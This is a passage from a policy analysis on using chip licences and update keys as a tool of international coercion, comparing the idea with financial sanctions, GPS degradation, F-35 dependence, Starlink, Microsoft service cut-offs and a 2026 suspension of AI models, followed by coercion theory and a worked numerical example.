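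The United States made a similar exception for dollar clearing. The Treasury ordered US banks to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts, but a general licence let energy-related payments continue until March 2025. With these exceptions in place and energy prices high, Russia ended 2022 with a record current-account surplus of more than $200 billion. Moscow also retaliated where Europe was most vulnerable, by cutting gas exports through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline.

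The EU has since slowly closed most of the gaps. In July 2025 it turned the ban on messaging into a ban on transactions, which forbids EU firms to do any business with a listed bank, whatever channel carries the instructions. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), these bans covered more than 100 Russian banks by July 2026. On 23 November the Commission proposed removing 60 banks from SWIFT, according to ABC News' *EU proposes sweeping new Russia sanctions targeting banks, crypto and sports events* (2026). All 27 governments must approve the plan and will probably change it.

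The best evidence on the effect of disconnection alone comes from the euro area's settlement records, which the economists Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch used in 2022 to follow payments to and from individual Russian bank accounts. They found that sanctions reduced these payments considerably and that exclusion from SWIFT had the largest effect of the measures they compared. The finding covers only payments between Russian and European banks and does not establish how much the Russian economy suffered.

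Damage to the wider economy took longer to appear. Russia's economy shrank by little more than 1 per cent in 2022, then grew by around 4 per cent in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending. By July 2026 the European Commission was reporting a contraction of 0.2 per cent in the first quarter and a forecast of 1.3 per cent growth for the year. It also reported that Russia had spent more than two-thirds of the liquid assets in its sovereign wealth fund. The Commission imposes these sanctions and has an interest in their success. Its figures also reflect trade bans and the cost of the war, as well as financial measures.

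Its statement that the EU has "effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the package, which penalises banks in other countries for still serving Russia. The sanctions have not brought about a withdrawal, and Russia is still fighting almost five years after the invasion. But they may be serving their second purpose, which is to make the war harder to pay for.

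### How clearing sanctions reach foreign firms

The case of BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, shows that a foreign firm that depends on dollars can be punished for violating US sanctions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* (2014) reports that the bank moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for Sudanese, Cuban and Iranian clients under US sanctions, with Sudan accounting for most of it.

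BNP knew that payments naming these clients would be blocked in New York, so it hid their names. In 2005 a compliance officer warned its Geneva subsidiary that nine of the subsidiary's Arab client banks did nothing but clear dollars for Sudanese banks. An American bank handling these payments would see only the Arab bank. In 2006, when US banks blocked some Cuban payments, BNP deleted the references to Cuba and resent the money as a lump sum.

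BNP pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act. It paid $8.97 billion, slightly more than the total it had moved, and 13 employees had to leave. Bloomberg's *BNP Paribas to Pay $8.97 Billion in U.S. Sanctions Plea Deal* noted that the case had reached the highest levels of French and American diplomacy, but this evidently did not prevent the penalty.

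New York's banking regulator also suspended part of BNP's dollar clearing for a year. The suspension began on 1 January 2015, six months after the settlement, and mainly covered the financing of oil, gas and commodities. BNP Paribas (2014) told investors that the affected business would clear its dollars through another bank, with no material impact on clients. The threat behind the settlement, a complete loss of dollar clearing, was far more serious because it would take away much of an international bank's business. BNP also agreed to process all of the group's dollar payments through its New York branch and to set up a department there to ensure that the bank complied with American sanctions worldwide.

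BNP's payments broke ordinary American sanctions law because they had passed through the United States. Secondary sanctions, by contrast, apply even when no American person, bank or product is involved. They work because most large companies need something else from the United States. The French oil company Total had a contract to develop an Iranian gas field when Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal. Total said in May 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing operations, and it left the project within months.

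The United States also used this method against Russia. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that threatened to close foreign banks' correspondent accounts if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Turkish banks began refusing Russian payments, and Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier.

The EU long objected to this practice but now does something similar. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia* lists transaction bans on a Mongolian bank, a Kyrgyz bank and two Indian branches of Russian banks. The package also lifted the ban on a bank in Azerbaijan because the bank had dealt with the reasons for its listing, which the Commission counts as a success. A bank in a third country usually earns little from the target compared with what it would lose under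 sanctions, so it is much easier to influence than the target's government.

### How often damage brings concessions

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007 edition) is the standard count of sanctions cases. It covers about 200 episodes since the First World War and finds that sanctions were at least partly successful in 34 per cent. They worked about half the time when the coercer wanted a modest change of policy, and roughly 30 per cent of the time or less when it wanted a major one, such as an end to a war. Financial sanctions did somewhat better than trade sanctions.

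The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40, and he found no sign in eight others that the target had made the concession. Elliott replied that Pape gave sanctions credit only when they worked without force, although governments often use the two together.

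Pape's stricter test is useful for assessing update authority because it measures what economic pressure achieves by itself. The Iran deal is a doubtful success by that test, since Israel and the United States were openly considering air strikes at the time. But both counts may understate the power of threats, because they consist mostly of sanctions that governments imposed and may miss targets that gave in to a private warning.

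These sanctions cause financial damage much more often than they win political concessions. The Russian banks lost their business with Europe within weeks, and Iran's oil revenue collapsed within about a year. But Iran took more than three years to sign a nuclear deal, and Russia has not withdrawn from Ukraine.

### What targets and allies built in response

The EU's main legal defence against American secondary sanctions is the blocking statute, a 1996 regulation. It forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions and lets them sue for damages caused by those sanctions. In August 2018 the EU extended it to the renewed sanctions on Iran. Total and most other large European companies left Iran anyway, because the penalties for violating the American sanctions were far larger than any that a European court would impose. A company could also say that it was leaving for commercial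 reasons. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned party without giving reasons, but may have to prove its motive if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American law.

France, Germany and Britain tried a more practical solution in January 2019 with INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without moving money into or out of the country. If a German firm sold medicine to an Iranian hospital while an Italian firm bought pistachios from an Iranian farmer, the Italian firm would pay the German one, and a partner body in Tehran would have the hospital pay the farmer. The scheme needed Europe to buy about as much from Iran as it sold there, but Iran could no longer sell Europe its oil. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its shareholders dissolved it in 2023. Ruggi adds that even a successful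 INSTEX would have left Iran dependent on a European-controlled financial hub.

Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians first talked of removing Russia from SWIFT. The system worked within Russia, where banks went on paying each other after March 2022. It has remained small abroad, with about 160 foreign members in some 20 countries at the beginning of 2024, compared with the more than 11,000 institutions that use SWIFT. Western governments also discourage others from joining. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), in its *21st package of sanctions*, said the Kyrgyz bank was banned in July 2026 because it was connected with SPFS.

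China's CIPS, which opened in 2015, is the most serious of the alternatives. Kikuchi and Liu counted 1,341 participating banks in June 2022. In 2024 CIPS processed about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion), over 40 per cent more than the year before. CHIPS handles the same value in dollar payments in less than three weeks. CIPS clears and settles payments in yuan, so it competes with CHIPS at least as much as with SWIFT, and many banks still use SWIFT messages to reach it. It helps countries willing to trade in yuan but is of little use to a company that needs dollars.

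Ruggi attributes the slow progress of SPFS and CIPS to network effects, since banks use SWIFT chiefly because other banks do. Both systems have kept some trade going under sanctions, which makes the sanctions less painful, but a country that uses only these two still cannot reach most of the world's banks.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

An owner whose chip licence lapses loses the use of a machine it has bought, whereas a bank cut off from SWIFT loses a service. The nearer financial equivalent is the freezing of some $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. However, Russia cannot release those reserves itself, because they are entries in the books of foreign institutions, while a chip sanction would fail if the owner broke the chip's protections.

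If an American vendor held the signing key for chip updates, one government could decide who received them, as with dollar clearing. A chip that needed signatures from several states would be closer to SWIFT. That arrangement has advantages for a target, because 27 EU governments have to agree on a disconnection and their exemptions accumulate. But a formal veto can be bypassed. In 2018, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks without European approval because Washington had threatened it. A shared key would be open to the same pressure if the companies or officials who operated it depended on one of the states for something else.

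Payment sanctions take effect faster than a refusal to renew chip licences would. SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks two days after the EU's decision, and in March 2022 the Russian banks had ten days. More recent bans have been slower. Noerr's *21st sanctions package* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the July 2026 ban on 33 banks took effect three weeks after its adoption. Refusing to renew 90-day chip licences would take longer still, and the target could use the time to bargain or to finish urgent work.

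Lifting restrictions on chips would bring relief faster than lifting financial sanctions. Iran regained its SWIFT connection in 2016, but foreign banks were afraid to use it. A chip would work again once it had a valid licence, without waiting for third parties to overcome their caution. The key holder could still refuse the next renewal, however, so the relief would be little more likely to last.

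A sanctioned bank can get around restrictions in many ways, such as using telex or going through a friendly bank in a third country, and BNP cleared its dollars through a competitor during its suspension. A locked chip has no such workaround, but a company in the target country can rent computing in a neighbouring country and send its data there, much as a sanctioned trader routes a payment through Dubai. Most commercial work would be easy to move this way, though work that involves regulated data or runs at sites cut off from the internet would be hard to move.

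The BNP case applies quite directly here. If the neighbouring data centre also runs on chips that need American licences, Washington can threaten to stop renewing those licences unless the operator turns away customers from the target country. The operator would have to weigh a few customers against its whole business, as BNP and Total did, and would probably comply. It could hardly claim ignorance if its licences required it to know its customers. This pressure would be hard to apply to a data centre that used Chinese chips, so the reach of a chip sanction would depend on how many third countries still bought American ones.

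The small size of Russia's SPFS and China's CIPS is poor evidence that customers would stay with American chips. Banks have stayed on SWIFT despite its repeated use for coercion because other banks use it, but a data centre can switch to another make of chip without waiting for others to switch.

Harm to bystanders has limited financial sanctions from the beginning. Gazprombank kept its access to SWIFT in 2022 because European companies needed to pay for Russian gas. In 2026 the EU was still making exceptions, including one that let its citizens withdraw their money from newly listed banks. Stopping a country's chips would do less harm to the coercer's own economy, because no American power station depends on a data centre in the target country. The harm would fall mainly on the target's firms and hospitals and on foreign customers who rent computing there. This would remove one of the restraints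 that operated in 2022. It would also make a baseline ruleset more valuable, because such a ruleset could keep a hospital's software running, as the energy exemptions kept European homes heated. Like those exemptions, however, the ruleset would reduce some of the pressure on the target.

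## Technology cut off or degraded after it was sold

Suppliers and governments have also cut off or degraded technology that customers already had, including satellite navigation, fighter jets, internet terminals, office software and, in June 2026, AI models. These cases resemble a lapsed chip licence more closely than payment sanctions do. In most of them, the supplier kept running part of the product after the sale and could withdraw that part without touching anything on the customer's premises. Commentators often cite all of these cases as proof that "kill switches" exist, but the evidence is far better for some than for others.

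### A navigation signal made worse on purpose

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of satellites that anyone with a receiver can use. The receiver calculates its position from how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. From 1990 the Pentagon put small, changing errors into the civilian signal, mainly by making the satellites' clocks appear to wander. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres. The Pentagon called this feature Selective Availability, and its own receivers had keys that removed the errors. According to Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000), a civilian user's calculated position drifted unpredictably, with errors of up to 100 metres and occasionally more.

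The United States added errors to the civilian GPS signal to deny accurate positions to enemies. It made no demands of the civilians and allies who got the same degraded signal. During the Gulf War the Pentagon turned the errors off, because it had too few military receivers and many of its troops carried civilian ones. Civilian users corrected the errors with differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known location measures the error and broadcasts a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, correcting errors that another part of the government had introduced.

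President Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) announced on 1 May that the degradation of GPS signals would end at midnight and that civilian positions would become up to ten times more accurate. The change reached all the satellites at once, a few minutes after midnight, according to *Selective Availability* on the US government's GPS website. Aviation Today collected rival explanations for the timing, including a wish to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. The more convincing explanation is that the Pentagon no longer needed a worldwide error because it was developing ways to deny GPS in a single region.

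The government said that it had no intention of ever using Selective Availability again, but the satellites still had the capability. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007), President George W. Bush accepted the Pentagon's advice that September to stop buying satellites with it. An archived version of *Selective Availability* explains that this would make the decision of 2000 permanent and remove an uncertainty that had worried civilian users worldwide. The first of the new GPS III satellites, which lack the capability, launched in December 2018, more than eighteen years after the government stopped using it.

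The European Commission proposed Galileo, a satellite navigation system under civilian control, in 1999. EU governments released the money for its development in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped degrading civilian GPS signals. The US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had objected in a letter to his European counterparts that Galileo's signals could interfere with military use of GPS, and a 2004 agreement settled which frequencies and signals each side would use. Galileo began initial services in December 2016, had cost more than €10 billion by 2020, and is now used alongside GPS in most new phones. Fear of American control over GPS was only one motive, since Europe also wanted an aerospace industry and better accuracy, but the end of the degradation clearly did not remove the case for an alternative.

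A similar story about India rests on weaker evidence. *The Times of India* reported in 2014 that Washington had refused India GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, and that this spurred India to build its own regional system. No public document confirms the refusal. It also seems implausible, because the satellites broadcast the same civilian signal to everyone below them. Indians still cite the story as a reason for having their own satellites.

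### Fighter jets that need their maker

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that about twenty countries fly or have ordered. In March 2025, shortly after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch in the jet was "more than just a rumour". He produced no evidence, and nobody has since. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

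Foreign operators of the F-35 depend heavily on the United States even if the jet has no kill switch. Before a mission, the jet loads a file of data on enemy radars and missiles, which lets it recognise threats and route around them. American laboratories in Florida supply these files to most foreign customers or help produce them. A jet with an old file still flies, but becomes easier to shoot down as the enemy changes its equipment. Spare parts come from a shared pool that the US Defense Department owns, and the software that schedules maintenance is also American. Israel negotiated the right to add its own systems and has much more freedom than other buyers.

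Iran is the best guide to how fast a cut-off of spare parts would work. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah and stopped supplying parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept a shrinking number flying through its eight-year war with Iraq by stripping some jets to repair others and by smuggling in parts. An F-35 operator would probably have less time, because software goes out of date faster than parts wear out and is harder to smuggle.

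The United States has withheld F-35s from a customer once, and it did so openly. In July 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme for accepting Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, which American officials feared could gather data on the jet. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and had formally taken ownership of its first aircraft, but these were still in the United States for pilot training and never left. The United States wanted Turkey to give up the missiles, but Turkey kept them and put more effort into its own fighter, the Kaan. The first Kaans use American engines, for which Turkey needs American export licences.

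Other customers reacted to the 2025 rumour in different ways. Portugal's defence minister said American unpredictability would affect his country's choice of a new fighter, and Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s. In Denmark, which President Trump was pressing to give up Greenland, the chairman of parliament's defence committee said he regretted supporting his country's purchase of F-35s. But that October the Danish government ordered 16 more. It presumably wanted jets that worked with the 27 it had already bought, and no European manufacturer sold a stealth fighter.

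### Satellite internet in Ukraine

Within weeks of the Russian invasion, Ukraine's military depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, for its communications. Users own their dishes, but each dish needs an active account, and SpaceX decides where its satellites provide a connection. It can therefore cut off a single dish or a whole stretch of the front. These powers closely resemble withholding a chip licence and enforcing a location rule on a chip, except that they take effect immediately, because a dish is useless without the satellites.

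CNN reported that about 1,300 of the Ukrainian military's Starlink terminals went offline in October 2022 in a dispute with SpaceX over fees. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Elon Musk had told an engineer in September 2022 to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was counter-attacking. Reuters said at least a hundred terminals lost service and an attempt to encircle Russian troops stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

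People often confuse this with a second episode from the same month. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the coverage had never been on and that Musk had refused a request to turn it on. In both episodes, if the accounts are right, one businessman made the decision under his own company's terms of service, apparently to avoid a Russian escalation rather than to extract anything from Kyiv.

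The one reported attempt to use a cutoff to extract a concession came from the US government. In February 2025, Reuters cited sources who said that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink unless it signed a minerals agreement. Musk called the report false. Ukraine signed a revised agreement in April, but by then Washington had also suspended and resumed military aid, so it is impossible to tell how much any Starlink threat contributed.

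In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX limited service there to terminals on a government-approved register, to cut off Russian units that had been buying Starlink dishes through middlemen. This is the best precedent for letting the licences of smuggled chips lapse. It also shows the need for a complete register, since Ukrainian soldiers with unregistered dishes lost service too. Claims later in 2026 that service in Ukraine had been deliberately slowed remain in dispute. Users at the front can do little to settle them, because congestion, Russian jamming and throttling all look like a slow connection.

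Ukraine has found no replacement for Starlink of comparable size. In April 2025 it had about 50,000 Starlink terminals, while the French-based operator Eutelsat connected fewer than 1,000 there. Eutelsat's share price had earlier more than tripled within days on hopes that it would take over from Starlink.

### Microsoft, the court and the refinery

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and so barred American companies from serving him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

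Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson confirmed the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said that Microsoft had been in touch with the court throughout. These statements could both be true, since the official could lose his account while the court kept its other services. Neither makes clear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account. The sanctions were meant to stop the court's cases against Israelis and Americans, but the court did not withdraw the warrant. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package.

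The other Microsoft case began on 18 July 2025, when the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara objected that neither American nor Indian law required this, and went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services within two days and said it was discussing with the EU how to keep them running.

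No government is known to have asked Microsoft to suspend service to Nayara, and nobody demanded anything of Nayara. Microsoft seems to have cut off a customer to be safe, much as banks stayed away from Iran after 2016. Nayara's lawsuit probably helped to reverse the decision because Microsoft has a large business in India. A chip vendor might make the same cautious mistake, and eight days without computing would affect its customer much as an intended sanction would.

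### The withdrawal of two AI models

By October 2026 the Trump administration had still not published its framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it ruled out sharing them with foreign governments. The framework is officially voluntary, but Conner had argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies cannot treat it as voluntary after what the government did in June to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

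Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, who use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

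The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks Commerce most likely relied on its export-control regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model stays on the company's servers. The House had passed a bill in January to cover such remote access, which suggests that existing law did not. A chip licence would be a file sent abroad, so the legal basis for withholding it would probably be firmer.

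The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers found the workaround and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and some observers suspected revenge. Neither account suggests that Washington was trying to coerce a foreign country.

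Foreign users lost access anyway. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists European governments, companies and research institutions among those cut off, along with NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA's inclusion is doubtful, because The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the agency had only received an invitation, which the order cancelled. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an older version called Mythos Preview.

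The ban applied to US allies too. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU negotiated with the White House rather than with Anthropic, which could not have restored access on its own.

Anthropic made the concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and faster warnings about misuse. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited such commitments when he lifted the controls on 30 June. A group of American organisations had got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* describes a list of approved entities whose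 foreign employees could use it too. Partners abroad were still waiting on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The cut-off clearly changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. OpenAI, however, is an American company subject to American law.

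It is harder to establish what foreign customers did. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) quotes President Emmanuel Macron of France as saying that his country would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. Businesses were less decided. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey in which 43 per cent of organisations put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that most executives he speaks to still have the same priorities, and that there was no ready alternative.

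Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* describes a surge in American companies' use of Chinese models in June. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, handled 29 per cent of that month's volume on a service that routes requests to many models, up from 11 per cent in April. But Quartz (2026) found that Chinese models had held over 30 per cent of companies' usage on OpenRouter, another such service, every week since early February, four months before the order. They were also 60 to 90 per cent cheaper. The order may have sped up a shift that price had already started.

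The order probably ended sooner because it was so broad. Americans had lost the model too, and Rozenshtein noted that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A register of licensed chips would let a government stop foreign data centres without inconveniencing anyone at home, so it would feel less pressure to relent.

### Suspected switches and proven ones

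| Case | State of the evidence | Who decided | Demand on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS errors, 1990–2000 | Proven | US government | None |
| Turkey's F-35s, 2019 | Proven | US government | Give up Russian missiles; Turkey refused |
| F-35 kill switch | None produced; Pentagon denies it | – | – |
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Anonymous sources; SpaceX disputes it | Reportedly Musk | None known |
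| Starlink threat, 2025 | Anonymous sources; Musk denies it | Reportedly US negotiators | Sign a minerals agreement |
| Unregistered Starlink terminals, 2026 | Proven | SpaceX, at Ukraine's request | None |
| Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | Loss proven; who closed the account is unclear | US sanctions, then Microsoft or the court | Drop cases; the court refused |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Proven | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None |
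| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Proven | US government | None on foreign users; new safeguards from Anthropic |

In every proven case, the supplier or government used accounts, deliveries or signals that everyone knew it controlled, rather than a secret device. A search for hidden switches, such as the one China accused Nvidia of building into its chips in 2025, may therefore miss the more likely threat. The search can also never reassure a customer, because the customer cannot inspect all of the supplier's code and has little reason to trust a denial from a supplier it fears.

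Fear that a seller could cut off or degrade a technology has influenced some purchases more than others. Europe paid for Galileo after the United States had stopped degrading GPS, while Denmark bought more F-35s even though Trump wanted it to give up Greenland. The difference seems to depend mostly on what alternatives the buyer could get, and how soon, rather than on how strong the evidence was that the seller could interfere.

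GPS is also the only one of these cases in which the supplier tried to end suspicion by removing the capability from the hardware. A chip vendor would find this much harder. GPS satellites could work without Selective Availability, the feature that degraded the civilian signal, but customers want a chip vendor to keep signing security fixes, and a vendor that can sign those could, at least in principle, also sign an update that degrades the chip.

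## When a threat to change chip rules would succeed

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, defines coercion as using threats to convince a target to bend to the coercer's will. He finds three parts in every instance: a threatened punishment, a demand, and an assurance, which is the coercer's promise, whether or not the target believes it, not to punish a target that complies. In most of the cases where people lost an accurate GPS signal, a Starlink connection or an AI model, nobody had demanded anything of them, so few could have kept it by complying. With chips, the threat would be to stop renewing the target's operating licences or to issue a rule that restricts what its chips may compute.

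### Other reasons to lock a chip

A government might lock another country's chips to punish it for something already done, regardless of what that country does next, rather than to coerce it. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, called for air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew of a captured American ship, as a warning to other hostage-takers.

A second motive is denial, or taking away a capability. A government that fears a rival's weapons research might lock the rival's chips just to stop the research. Western sanctions on Russia have worked partly this way. Drezner pointed to reports that Russia was running short of precision-guided munitions, and argued that if the sanctions succeeded, they would do so by means other than coercion or deterrence.

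Coercion works best when no chip has to be locked, while denial works best when every chip is locked. This follows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between coercion and brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In Schelling's example, a prison system meant to frighten people into obeying the law succeeds when few people are behind bars, but one meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds when many are.

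Enforcing an agreed rule differs from coercion. Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model above a certain size, and their chips block any run that exceeds it. Each owner accepted the rule in advance and knows what triggers it. Enforcement becomes coercion when the key holder uses its power to sign chip updates to get something outside the agreement, such as a tariff cut.

It can be hard for a target to tell whether a rival government wants a concession or wants to deny it computing power. A government that wants denial has no reason to unlock the chips in return for a concession, so a target that suspects this motive has no reason to offer one.

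### What the target has to believe

A threat has to carry serious harm to succeed, but many that do still fail. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) compares two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but Iraq gave up none of Kuwait until an army drove it out. The United States put far milder pressure on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees to make it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, but he lost the 1992 election and his successor agreed to the American terms.

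Drezner (2022), in *How not to sanction*, puts much of the blame for such failures on the demands. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s and those that President Trump restored on Iran in 2018 came with long lists of enormous demands and an unstated hope that the regime would fall. Iran's official reserves dropped from $122.5 billion in 2018 to $4 billion in 2020, but Iran still made no nuclear concession. A government that thinks the coercer wants to remove it gains little by negotiating. Demands about AI could easily fail in the same way. A target can stop a named training run and prove it, but it cannot satisfy a demand to stop threatening America's technological lead.

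The target must also believe that the coercer is willing to act. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* discusses threats that commit a country to something it might prefer not to do. Expiring licences make that commitment easier, because the coercer can carry out the threat by not renewing them. They also make it harder to assure the target that compliance will be rewarded with continued renewals, since the coercer has to act each time to keep that promise.

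Schelling insisted that a threat works only with an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies, and Pauly thinks governments have neglected such assurances. He cites counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method. He also found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987. He attributes the poor record to what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the assurance less believable. For example, a bigger gun makes a mugger more frightening, but it also makes him more able to shoot his victim after taking the wallet.

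*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The versions differed in whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and in whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or gone back to press for more.

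On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 of a point and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. When China kept the bargain with Vietnam, belief in the assurance rose by about 0.3, belief in the threat did not fall, and respondents were about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Military superiority still helped China on balance, despite the dilemma. The respondents were ordinary citizens reacting to one hypothetical crisis, and a cabinet might reason differently.

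Pauly's evidence comes from the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The Iranian case fits his argument awkwardly, because Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 although nobody had tried to give it assurances. It apparently acted out of fear after the American invasion of Iraq. Pauly counts this as only a partial concession, since Iran moved some of the work underground. Still, it seems that a frightening enough threat can achieve something without assurances.

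### An illustrative calculation

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how these conditions combine. Let S be the target's loss from a cut-off and D the cost to it of giving in. The chance of a cut-off is p if the target refuses and q if it complies. Refusing costs the target p × S on average. Complying costs D, plus q × S because the cut-off may come anyway. The target therefore does better by complying when

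D < (p − q) × S

Suppose a country's AI chips do work worth $100 million a month and would take 24 months to replace. The update lifetime, after which chips lock unless they are renewed, is three months, and the owners have just renewed every chip. After a refusal, the chips run for three months and then stand idle for 21, so S is about $2.1 billion.

| Update lifetime | S | p | q | Largest acceptable demand |
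|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2.1 billion | 0.6 | 0.2 | $840 million |
| 3 months | $2.1 billion | 0.6 | 0.5 | $210 million |
| 3 months | $2.1 billion | 0.9 | 0.7 | $420 million |
| 18 months | $600 million | 0.6 | 0.2 | $240 million |
| 18 months | $600 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | $60 million |

The first two rows describe the same threat to the same chips, but the assurance is weaker in the second, so the coercer can get only a quarter as much. In the third row, the coercer has made its threat nearly certain, perhaps by writing it into a law that is hard to repeal. This also makes the threat hard to call off, so the coercer can get only half as much as in the first row.

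An 18-month lifetime leaves only six months without chips and cuts S to $600 million, but only if the owners have just renewed all their chips. If expiry dates are spread evenly, the average chip has nine months left and S is $1.5 billion. An owner who fears a cut-off should therefore renew as early and as often as the key holder allows.

The target can also comply to gain time. It might accept the first demand and order replacement chips the same day. A year later it would have only 12 months left to wait for them, and S would be $900 million. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, the largest demand it would accept would have fallen from $840 million to $360 million.

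Real governments may not reason the way this model assumes. The political scientists Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions from a game-theoretic model of sanctions bargaining and found no support for them. Their results suggest that the two sides may pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory expects. A proud government might refuse a demand worth $10 million, while a frightened one might accept a demand worth $2 billion. The model used here can show the direction in which each change would shift the outcome, but its dollar figures should not be taken as forecasts.

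### Why a reusable power is hard to trust

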